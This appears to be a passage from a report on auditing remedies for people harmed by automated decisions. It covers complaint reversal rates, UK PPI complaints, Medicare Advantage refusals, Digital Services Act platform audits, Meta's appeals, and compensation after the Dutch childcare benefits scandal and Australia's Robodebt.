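The FCA used a similar method on complaints when it examined samples of PPI complaint files at 18 medium-sized firms to see whether the decisions and payments were fair. It found that six firms mostly treated people fairly and the other 12 posed a high risk of harming them. As a result of its wider work on PPI, firms agreed to reassess 2.5 million complaints that they had rejected or possibly underpaid.

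Without this kind of review, an auditor can't interpret a reversal rate. Consider two invented agencies:

| | Agency X | Agency Y |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 30 | 600 |
| Appeals | 40 | 40 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 30 | 40 |
| Refusals reversed, all of them wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Reversal rate | 75% | 75% |
| People still wrongly refused | 0 | 570 |

Agency X and Agency Y publish the same reversal rate, but X makes few mistakes and corrects them all, while Y gets most of its refusals wrong and rejects a quarter of the valid appeals it receives. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the first decisions were good or that reviewers uphold every decision regardless of its merits.

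The real figures for Medicare Advantage have the same problem. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their representatives appealed against 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones they reconsidered:

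0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 9.3% of all refusals

That is about 380,000 reversals. Nobody appealed against the other 3.6 million or so refusals, and the figures can't show how many of those were wrong. KFF, a health policy research organisation, says the reversal rate may be high because insurers were wrong to refuse or because the original requests lacked documents that doctors supplied later. The insurer's initial decision would be bad only in the first case.

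Appeals and random samples can give very different error rates. In an earlier report, the health inspectors found that insurers had overturned about 75% of the refusals that were appealed between 2014 and 2016. In their random sample from 2019, only 13% of refused treatment requests met the coverage rules. The periods and methods differ, but people presumably appeal mostly when they have a strong case, so applying the 75% to all refusals would greatly exaggerate the number of errors.

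An auditor also can't tell from reversal rates which insurers or markets give patients the fairest hearing, so ranking them by those rates would be a mistake. In 2024 the rate ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. For 2025, Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* gives rates of 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for private plans under Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and 43% for plans sold through the public insurance marketplaces.

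The FCA sets no target for the share of complaints that firms should uphold, but it investigates when a firm's rate is much lower than its competitors' or falls sharply. PPI shows why a target would have been a bad idea. In 2011 the larger firms paid over 90% of complainants, mainly as "goodwill", without assessing whether they had a case. Once firms began assessing complaints individually, the average rate fell to 60% by late 2012, and the FCA concluded that firms were rejecting too many. Neither rate was a good measure of how many people had bought an unsuitable policy.

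Ombudsmen provide an independent check on how firms decide complaints. The Financial Ombudsman Service overturned 88% of the firms' decisions it reviewed on payment protection insurance in the second half of 2011, and 56% in the second half of 2013. The fall suggests that firms were deciding complaints better, though the mix of policies also affected the rate. But the ombudsman received only about one case for every four complaints that firms rejected, so an auditor still needs to review a random sample of the rejected complaints that never reached it.

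### Following the money and the fault

The auditor should check that people who won their appeals were paid, by matching a sample of reversals with bank records and asking some of those people whether they received the money. The auditor should also check the amount. Some of the six firms that the FCA had found mostly fair were still underpaying borrowers who had refinanced one loan with another several times and bought a new policy each time. The firms hadn't fully counted the combined cost.

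The auditor can take a few people who won their appeals and look them up in every database the software reads, to check that no fraud flag or other error remains.

Finally, the auditor checks whether complaints led to a change in the system. In the Dutch welfare case, de Troya and colleagues identified a risk that staff would handle each complaint separately and miss a shared cause. Even an organisation that finds the cause may not fix it. For *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024), the FCA examined 40 firms, each with at least 90 complaints to the ombudsman in the previous three years. Most had a procedure for finding the causes of complaints. Some seemed to treat finishing the analysis as the goal, and many that made changes didn't say whether they had checked that the changes worked.

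One of these firms found that human error had caused a rise in complaints and gave its staff more support. It didn't consider whether to improve its other safeguards or compensate customers who hadn't complained. The FCA admits that a review of documents can miss discussions that nobody wrote down, so an auditor should interview the people who run the system as well as read the minutes.

An American insurer refused to pay a $108 claim for physical therapy because its software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for the clinic, so the clinic appeared to have no contract with the insurer. When inspectors asked about the claim, the insurer discovered the error, paid the claim, and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 others. An auditor testing this remedy should check whether the insurer corrected those claims too, then run some of them through the repaired software.

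Before the main experiment on X, the researchers ran a similar check. They posted the same picture several times and reported one copy. X removed that copy and left the others online, even when they came from the same account, so a victim would have had to find and report every copy herself.

A fall in complaints is weak evidence of a repair, because people may have given up or been unable to find the form. For PPI, the FCA had outside consultants test new samples of complaints after firms changed their procedures. It also asked the responsible senior executives to formally confirm that the changes were complete. Having to confirm this gives executives a personal reason to make sure the changes are done properly, but the new samples are much better evidence of a repair.

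### The tools auditors lack

Auditors have very little software for testing remedies, though they have plenty for testing models. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools for AI audits, counting checklists, guides and databases as well as software. They sorted the tools by the audit stage each supports and interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations.

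| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data | 42 |
| Advocacy, such as organising a community's response to a harm | 13 |
| Controlled access to a company's models and data | 12 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

These numbers add up to more than 390, so some tools apparently support several stages. The first category includes 75 statements of principles and similar documents, from which an auditor can learn what an organisation hopes to do. None of the seven stages involves checking whether a harmed person received anything. The closest tools are those for reporting incidents, which come before a remedy, and those for advocacy, which help people demand one.

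The survey ended in September 2023 and covered mostly English-language tools from Western organisations, so more tools may exist. Most of the seven tests also depend more on skilled caseworkers and a way to pick files at random than on special software. But two new tools would be useful: one that searches decision logs for cases resembling a successful complaint, and one that lets complainants confirm privately that their money has arrived.

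Lack of access is a bigger obstacle for auditors than lack of software. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually admit only people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. An outsider can file test complaints without permission, but sampling closed cases requires a complete list that only the organisation has.

### Privacy, distress and deception

Complaint files contain medical records, bank statements and sometimes intimate images, and the people in them never agreed to let an auditor read them. Sampling helps, because an auditor who needs only 59 files doesn't have to copy all 59,000. Reviewers can read the sampled files on the organisation's premises with names removed. To contact people, the auditor can choose the sample and have the organisation post the letters, with replies going straight to the auditor. That way the auditor doesn't need everyone's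 address and the organisation doesn't learn who replied.

Contact can also hurt people. Li and colleagues describe the work of finding and reporting intimate images as invariably traumatic, and a call from an auditor months later could revive the trauma. The auditor should get as much as possible from payment records and files, then ask people only for what is missing. They can answer "Did the money arrive?" without retelling what happened. They should be able to ignore the request, or answer through a support organisation they trust.

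This protection weakens the evidence. If only 20 of 59 people reply, most of them may be unusually angry or pleased. The report should give the response rate and not count a missing reply as a yes.

Test complaints don't involve real victims, but they do require deception. Li and colleagues' university classified their study as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects. The researchers took this as a sign that review boards alone can't be relied on for ethical guidance. They ran the invented faces through facial recognition and image searches to check that the faces didn't match real people. They chose X over Reddit because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures. They didn't promote the posts, which averaged about eight views each. Their 25 copyright notices added about 0.017% to the more than 150,000 that X received in a year.

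These precautions were sensible, but the researchers still sent legal notices under invented names and addresses. An auditor who did the same to a benefits agency might be committing fraud. Safer options are to follow real complainants who agree to take part, or to have a senior manager create test records without telling the staff who handle complaints. Auditors shouldn't send fake emergencies to a service that handles real ones, since even a short delay could put someone in danger.

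### Cost and targets

A full set of tests takes time, but the sampling is manageable. If two reviewers each spend two hours on each of 59 files, the work takes 236 hours, or about six weeks for one person. Medical cases would cost more because they need doctors. An auditor can start with the quickest checks, such as reading refusal letters and trying the complaint form, and save the longer reviews for places where those checks reveal a problem.

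The FCA limited its review of root causes to 40 firms partly to avoid overburdening them. It suggests that small firms listen to a sample of calls, or compare a few customer contacts before and after a change. For a much larger review, the FCA can make the firm pay for outside consultants but control the scope itself. All seven tests would be excessive for a small charity that uses a chatbot to answer questions, but they are much easier to justify for an agency whose software can stop someone's income.

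Performance targets, especially those that reward staff for closing cases quickly, can undermine the tests. If the agency in the example marked its 180 undecided appeals as "abandoned", its backlog would disappear and every remaining appeal would have a decision, but nobody else would get any money. Staff can also make a case look faster by counting from the day they log it instead of the day the person first wrote. The auditor should measure time from that first contact, report undecided cases alongside closed ones, and include abandoned and withdrawn cases in the sample.

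The remedy rate would be a better target than speed, but an organisation could manipulate the rate too. If the agency admitted to only 2,000 wrong refusals instead of 10,000, the same 454 payments would give it a remedy rate of almost 23%. The auditor should therefore make its own estimate of how many people were harmed, even if the agency supplies all the other figures.

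## What European platform audits found about complaint handling

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to give users reasons for moderation decisions and a way to challenge them. The largest platforms must also pay an outside auditor to check every year that they do so, and must publish the auditor's report. In the two rounds of reports published in 2024 and 2025, most of the faults auditors recorded in complaint handling were late or incomplete replies. The reports contain much less about whether platforms decided complaints correctly, which is harder to judge.

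### The yearly audit

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted 23 such platforms and two search engines in 2025. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor normally recommends changes, and the company must publish what it will do or why it refuses.

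*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets more detailed rules. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance and have a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors would reasonably affect their conclusions. Their tests can draw on experiments, checks of algorithms, documents and interviews.

An auditor's overall opinion on a platform is negative if its opinion on even one duty is negative. In 2025, 19 of the 23 published reports had a negative overall opinion. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) criticizes this rule because the auditing firm EY found that Google's five services met 331 of 352 duties, yet gave all five a negative overall opinion. The criticism is fair, since the opinions on individual duties are much more informative than the overall opinion.

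### Four duties to users

Suppose Ana reports a post as an illegal threat and the platform removes it. Ben, who wrote the post, says it was a joke. The DSA gives both of them rights.

| Article | What the platform must do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 16, notices | Offer an easy way to report illegal content, confirm receipt, decide promptly and carefully, and tell the reporter the decision and how to challenge it | Ana |
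| 17, statements of reasons | Explain the restriction, including the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it | Ben |
| 20, internal complaints | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, decide them promptly and without arbitrariness, and tell the complainant the outcome | Ben, or Ana if the platform had left the post up |
| 21, outside dispute settlement | Tell users about certified outside bodies and cooperate with them | Either |

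If a complaint under Article 20 gives a platform sufficient grounds to think its decision was wrong, it must reverse that decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't leave them entirely to software. An outside body normally has 90 days to decide a dispute. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

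These duties mostly provide what the UN principles call restitution, such as restoring a post or reopening an account. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of the Act, but it falls outside the chapter that auditors check. A shopkeeper who loses two months of sales because of a wrongful suspension could sue, but a DSA auditor doesn't have to check whether such users are ever compensated.

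### From benchmark to opinion

EY's second-round audit of Google Play, Google's app store, shows how an auditor judges compliance with a legal duty. Article 16.1 requires a reporting mechanism that is easy to access. EY required a control to work for at least 95% of the year, with an error rate of no more than 5% and no other serious problem. It found that some users couldn't report illegal e-books and audiobooks in the Android app from January 2025 until the audit period ended on 31 May, though they could still do so through other apps, the web store or an online form. EY gave a positive opinion with comments and recommended that Google consider offering the mechanism to everyone in the app.

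EY gave Google Maps a negative opinion on a different duty. Platforms must publish their terms and conditions in every official language of the countries they serve, and one Google Maps document was available in only three of the 24 languages until late April 2025. The harsher opinion is defensible, since the law requires every language while "easy to access" leaves room for judgement. But some users would surely mind a missing reporting tool more than an untranslated document, so the opinions are a poor guide to how much a fault affects people.

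Duties to act quickly are harder to judge because the law says "without undue delay" and gives no number of days, so someone has to choose a benchmark. In EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), Google's management was responsible for choosing it and for interpreting the law. EY assessed whether the requirements Google applied were appropriate, but gave no opinion on Google's legal interpretations.

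The choice of benchmark can decide an audit's result. Suppose a platform promises to answer complaints within seven days, and the auditor allows up to 5% of replies to be late. The auditor finds 8 late replies in a sample of 200 complaints, so the platform passes with 4%. If it had promised to answer within three days, 30 of the same 200 replies might have been late, and it would have failed with 15%, even though the complainants would have waited just as long. So a platform with a negative audit opinion doesn't necessarily treat people worse than one with a positive opinion.

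With a 5% threshold, a platform that decides 2 million complaints a year could answer 100,000 of them late and stay within the limit. The rule about 95% of the year would let a control fail for about 18 days. If 3% of complaints were in Greek and the platform answered only the Greek ones late, the overall error rate would be 3%. EY's threshold would let an auditor treat this as a serious problem anyway, but the auditor would first have to sort the complaints by language.

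None of EY's outstanding recommendations to Google in the second round concerned Article 20, which is mildly reassuring about Google's complaint handling. However, the list leaves out faults that Google had fixed by the end of the audit, so EY may still have found problems with complaint handling.

### Two auditors at X

FTI Consulting carried out X's first audit, published in 2024 as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*. The audit was relatively critical, and X then hired BDO for the next round, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

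The firms used different standards. FTI followed those of ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors. BDO followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for audits of things other than past financial accounts. Solarova and colleagues describe the first round of audits as following ISAE 3000, so FTI's choice was unusual. FTI also wrote its own definition of reasonable assurance, "a level of comfort short of a guarantee", because it said no other relevant definition existed. The Commission's regulation already contained a stricter one.

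FTI found that X promptly confirmed receipt of reports of illegal content and told the people who filed them the outcome and their options for redress. But FTI couldn't gather enough evidence to judge whether X handled the reports in a timely, diligent and objective way.

FTI did find signs of unfairness elsewhere. X appeared to enforce its rules differently for verified accounts and accounts with many followers, and FTI recommended standard procedures for everyone. FTI also found that X didn't tell advertisers how to seek redress when it paused their advertising revenue.

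A year later, BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave no opinion on how X handled reports of illegal content or told people the outcome, because the Commission was investigating both. So after two annual audits, the public still had no auditor's opinion on whether X handled these reports fairly.

BDO reached conclusions on all six parts of Article 20, and each was either positive or positive with comments. For outside dispute settlement, X said that no cases had occurred during the period, so BDO examined only the design of X's process and didn't test how it worked. An auditor could easily check X's statement by asking the certified dispute bodies whether they had received any cases about X. If they hadn't, the auditor could look at whether X's decision letters mentioned these bodies, since users who don't know about them are unlikely to use them.

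### Results from the second round

KPMG's comparison of the 23 reports published in 2025 is the most convenient summary, though KPMG also audits platforms under the DSA and so has an interest in how people see this work. The table shows the share of opinions that were negative.

| Duty | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| All duties | 11% | 6% |
| Telling people who report content about the decision (16.5) | 15% | 43% |
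| Handling those reports promptly and carefully (16.6) | 36% | 14% |
| Giving reasons for a restriction (17.1) | 26% | 5% |
| Telling complainants the outcome (20.5) | 15% | 24% |
| Outside dispute settlement (21) | 0% | 5% to 10% |

The platforms improved on most duties but got worse at telling people what they had decided. That duty, set out in Article 16.5, received more negative audit opinions than any other in the Act. Only 19% of platforms received a fully positive opinion on it.

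These percentages describe very few companies. The 2025 figures for 16.5 and 20.5 correspond to nine and five of the 21 platforms, while 15% of the first-round reports would be about three. Four platforms published their first audits in 2025. Even if all four received a negative opinion on 16.5, at least five of the nine negative opinions went to platforms that had been audited before. Newcomers could therefore account for the whole rise in negative opinions on 20.5 but only part of the rise on 16.5. Auditors may also have become stricter in their second year, or platforms may have changed their benchmarks, so the percentages don't establish that service got worse.

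KPMG summarises the reasons that auditors gave for their criticisms:

- **Reports of illegal content.** Confirmations arrived late or never. Some platforms made people log in before they could report anything.
- **Statements of reasons.** Many left out the legal basis, the use of automation or the ways to challenge the decision. Some arrived after the restriction, or not at all.
- **Internal complaints.** Platforms took too long to decide complaints, or to tell people the outcome and their further options. Some restricted the disputed content or account data too early.
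- **Outside disputes.** Platforms had no documented process, and many of their decision templates lacked information about the dispute bodies.

Auditors recommended automating notifications, standardising templates and monitoring the process more closely. KPMG found that platforms had made short-term corrections but found little evidence of lasting improvement. Templates should be among the easier things to fix, so the third round of audits will be a reasonable test of how seriously platforms take the recommendations.

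### What a prompt reply shows

Delay can make a remedy worthless. A candidate gains little if a platform restores a campaign post the day after the election, and a small business may not survive a long suspension. Platforms also harm users by not telling them how to complain. Auditors are right to test for both problems, and dates and templates give them clear evidence.

A prompt and complete reply can still be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people appeal against removals and 300 of them are right. The platform rejects all 1,000 appeals within a minute, and each rejection gives a reason and lists the outside dispute bodies. An auditor who checked only the dates and templates would find no errors, even though 300 of the rejections were wrong.

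Articles 20.4 and 20.6 should prevent this. The first requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and without arbitrariness, and the second requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. In KPMG's figures for 2025, 14% of platforms received a negative opinion on 20.4 and none did on 20.6. Platforms did better on these requirements than on telling people the outcome, but what the results mean depends on how auditors tested compliance. To check for arbitrariness, an auditor has to decide a sample of complaints again, or at least compare how the platform treated similar cases.

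KPMG found that auditors used a mix of control tests and substantive tests, and that some reports didn't consistently specify the approach for each duty. Without that information, a positive opinion on Article 20.4 could mean that an expert read hundreds of complaints and agreed with the platform, or that the auditor only read the platform's manual. A useful report would include how many complaints the auditor reassessed, how often the auditor disagreed with the platform, and whether the disagreements affected some groups more than others. It would also list the platform's benchmark in days next to the average and longest waits, so readers could judge whether the benchmark was reasonable.

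### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues examined how the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered recommendation systems, advertising to minors and advertising based on sensitive personal data. They found that auditors used inconsistent methods for the same duties and often lacked technical depth. This is partly because the law doesn't define phrases such as "plain and intelligible language", so platforms and auditors choose their own interpretations. EY examined parts of YouTube's algorithms but expressly gave no assurance on their design, operation or monitoring.

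The study proposes that auditors simulate users and record how the platform responds. To test the ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling, an auditor could create accounts for several invented 15-year-olds, give each a different interest, and see whether the advertisements start to match those interests. If the football fan sees football boots and the musician sees guitars, the auditor has evidence of profiling that couldn't be found in policy documents. The Commission's regulation already allows experiments, so auditors could do this without a change in the law.

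According to the study, small choices in a simulation, such as the length of a session or the details of an account, can change the result. An auditor would need to publish these choices and repeat the test with different ones. Very rigid rules for simulations could make results easier to compare, but they might not suit every platform or keep up with changes to the algorithms.

The study doesn't cover complaint handling, but its method would work there too. Researchers have tested how X responds to reports of fake nude images. An auditor could test appeals similarly by having test accounts post harmless material that the platform tends to remove by mistake. Half of the appeals would include proof that the material was harmless, and the other half only an objection. If the platform rejected both halves equally often, its reviewers probably weren't using the evidence.

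### Meta's appeals

An audit and an investigation of the same duty reached very different conclusions about Meta's Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission opened its investigation in April 2024. In October 2025, it provisionally found that Meta didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, as reported in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Users apparently couldn't give an explanation or attach evidence when they appealed, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. The Commission also criticised the reporting process for unnecessary steps and confusing design. Meta denied breaking the law, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

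The corresponding duty in the audits is Article 20.3, which requires a complaint system that is easy to use and helps people submit precise, well-supported complaints. In KPMG's figures for 2025, no platform received a negative opinion on this duty, but auditors couldn't reach a conclusion on three. Facebook and Instagram were probably two of these, since KPMG reports that their auditor gave no overall opinion and often no opinion on individual duties, mainly because of the Commission's investigations. The Commission provisionally found that Meta had breached this duty, but the auditors published no such finding.

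The auditor did not report whether Meta's appeal form had a space for an explanation, although Meta (2024) said that more than 40 of its staff had spent over 20,000 hours supporting the first audit. Anyone with an account and a removed post could have checked this within minutes. An auditor may have good reasons to leave the legal conclusion to the Commission during an investigation, but could still describe the form.

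On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) describes the main changes. People who appeal moderation decisions will get a text box and can attach up to three files. People who report illegal content will reach the form within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and can choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation. Meta will also remove emotionally manipulative wording, including prompts to consult a lawyer first.

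The Commission has closed this part of the case without a fine. It told the German news site netzpolitik.org that the closure doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). Other parts of the investigation continue, including those on deceptive advertising and the visibility of political content.

The promises improve the evidence users can send to Meta but don't specify how Meta will handle it. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship and documented more than 360 reports in EU countries in 2026. She told netzpolitik.org that account holders say their attempts to get meaningful redress under the DSA have largely failed. She wants Meta to explain who will review the new evidence and how much of the review it will automate. She also wants the Commission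 to push for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Her figures come from people who contacted a campaigning group, so they can't measure how often Meta makes mistakes, but her questions about the review process are good ones for an auditor to ask.

The auditor could answer these questions from Meta's logs by checking how often a person opened the attached files before deciding an appeal, and how long they spent on it. For successful appeals, the auditor should also measure how long each account stayed closed, counting from the suspension rather than the appeal.

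The third round of audits covers 2025 to 2026, and if platforms follow the pattern of the second, they will publish the reports around late November or early December 2026. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* predicts that these audits will cover more subjects, including disinformation and researchers' access to data. They should show whether platforms have got better at telling people about decisions. But Meta has until the end of March 2027 to change its appeal form, so the fourth round will probably be the first that can test the new form.

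## Audits of compensation after mass errors by government systems

Governments in the Netherlands, Australia and the US state of Michigan each demanded benefit money back from tens of thousands of people who often didn't owe it, and later had to compensate them. Auditors, courts and inquiries have since examined the compensation as well as the original errors. Only the Dutch system included a model that learned from data, so an audit programme limited to machine learning would have missed the other two, which applied fixed rules automatically.

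### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. Between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax authority stopped many parents' benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. People lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The tax authority admitted that it had singled out 11,000 people for extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

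From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and concluded that this was discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

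The model was only used to select whom to check, and the ruinous demands came from how officials and courts interpreted the law. Suppose a parent's childcare cost €12,000 a year, with the benefit covering €10,500 and the parent owing the other €1,500. If she could prove paying only €1,300 of her share, she could have to return the whole €10,500. Officials could also label a parent's mistake as deliberate or grossly negligent, which ruled out an affordable repayment plan. A separate team investigated childminding agencies suspected of fraud, and the authority stopped the benefits of parents who used them.

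Parents qualify for compensation if officials treated them with bias, applied the rules too harshly or wrongly gave them that label. None of these grounds depends on whether the model selected the parents, so the number of recognised victims doesn't measure how many people the model harmed.

### How the Dutch scheme pays

Parents have to apply for compensation. An agency set up for the purpose first does a quick check, and parents who pass receive a flat €30,000. Ergin and Palmen (2025) explain in *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* that the agency then makes a full assessment. It can increase the payment but doesn't reduce it below €30,000. Parents who fail the quick check also get a full assessment.

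Parents with further losses, such as a lost job or home, can claim additional damages. The scheme also pays off debts, and municipalities offer help with matters such as housing and health. The figures below come from the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers the government gave members of parliament in March.

| Measure | Latest figure in the answers |
|---|---|
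| Parents with a decision after the full assessment | Almost 70,000 |
| Recognised victims | 43,753 |
| Victims who failed the quick check but passed the full assessment | 14,805 |
| Average payment after the full assessment | About €40,400 |
| Victims who received exactly €30,000 after the full assessment | About 60% |
| Objections still waiting for a decision | 8,703 |
| Cost of the whole operation to the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion |

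### Waiting times

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending, began checking the compensation for parents early. It planned to measure how quickly parents were paid and assess whether the procedures for deciding and paying claims were sound, according to its *Court of Audit to look into operation to rectify repayment* (2020). Its staff would examine individual files and interview the agency's employees, parents who had received compensation and parents still waiting.

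Six years later, delay is still the scheme's clearest failure. The committee that advises on objections takes 21 weeks on average, while the law gives the agency 12 weeks for the whole decision, or 18 with an extension. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a particular date. It missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%.

The agency has to pay a penalty when it misses such a deadline. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Two lower courts have continued to impose them, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency ANP. The penalties give parents some money for the wait, but they can't make an overloaded agency work faster.

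Claims for additional damages are even further behind. More than 20,000 parents had applied by June 2026, and the government expected about 26,000 in total. Parents can choose between two main routes. SGH, a foundation, listens to their story and works out an amount. MijnHerstel is a government website where they list their losses themselves.

Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five parents choose SGH, although it takes three times as long to make an offer. SGH completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. It had about 7,250 claims in July:

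7,250 / 300 ≈ 24 months

7,250 / 675 ≈ 11 months

These estimates do not include new applicants. Parents were also waiting 180 days before SGH started on their claims, according to a newspaper report cited in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026). MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, but only about 75 parents signed an agreement through it in its first half-year, so its speed is still largely unproven.

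### People missed and people paid by mistake

About a third of all recognised victims (14,805 of 43,753) failed the quick check. These people would have received nothing if the government had relied on that check alone. The full assessment may have been too generous, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that the quick check was done carelessly.

That possibility became a public dispute in June 2026, when the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 recipients weren't victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) explains how this could have happened. The tax authority had stopped some parents' benefits because they hadn't answered its letters. If a parent told the compensation agency that no letter had come, and the agency couldn't find a copy, it believed the parent. But the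 tax authority also had a log of letters sent and replies received, and the government's internal audit service confirmed early in 2026 that the log was accurate.

According to the newspaper NRC, 46% of the recognised victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal should not have qualified for compensation. The government paid them at least €600 million, which they will not have to return. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that officials had ignored internal warnings, which contributed to delays for genuine victims.

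The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, rejected NRC's account as incorrect and incomplete in a letter of 3 July, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The log records that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent responded. An earlier letter of 17 March, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), gives two further reasons for caution. Some parents handed in documents at a tax office, where staff didn't always record them properly. And once the agency had recognised a parent because of a missing letter, it didn't look for other grounds, so the parent might have qualified anyway.

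These are good reasons not to treat 20,000 as an established number, but weaker reasons for having no estimate at all. Palmen refuses to reassess everyone because it would cause distress and delay, but an auditor could estimate the error rate from a random sample of 400 recipients, with a guarantee that nobody would lose any money. If 46% of the sample did not qualify, the true share would probably be between 41% and 51%. Some parents would decline to take part, making the estimate less certain, but it would still be much better than relying on either anonymous sources or a ministry defending its own scheme.

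Nobody knows how many victims never applied for compensation. The scheme's figures cover only applicants, so they can't show what share of victims it reached. The National Ombudsman found that parents still received inadequate information about their rights and the compensation available, according to the childcare site Kiddie.nl's *Ombudsman*. To find victims who never applied, an auditor would have to sample parents whose benefits the authority had stopped, whether or not they had applied, as in the first of the seven remedy tests.

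The scheme has also struggled to compensate children, who can receive a flat payment of up to €10,000, depending on their age. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for the damage suffered by one affected parent's children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The ruling concerns a single family, but Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) have asked the government about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. Compensation also doesn't establish whether social workers should have removed a child from a family, and a promised review of the files of all the children taken into care isn't going ahead for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026).

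### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple calculation rather than machine learning. The welfare agency compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't provide other evidence, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

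Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half:

annual income = 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000

averaged income = A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

For example, a woman may have earned nothing during her 13 fortnights on benefits, but the calculation gives her an income of A$1,000 in each. If that much income would reduce her benefit by A$400 a fortnight, she appears to owe 13 × A$400 = A$5,200. To disprove the debt, she would need payslips that could be several years old.

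Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches by hand and pursued about 20,000 cases a year. Automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. Staff had also used the averaging before Robodebt, but they were expected to make further enquiries.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the government had received repeated warnings. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging would be unlawful without a change in the law. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The agency didn't appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding precedent. It accepted the result for the person who had complained and continued to use the method on everyone else.

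External lawyers also advised in 2018 that the method was unlawful, but the department left their advice in draft. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was legal, and the commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

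Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission recommended that the government have a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise wider legal problems and referring them to senior lawyers. An auditor could not have found this failure from reversal rates alone.

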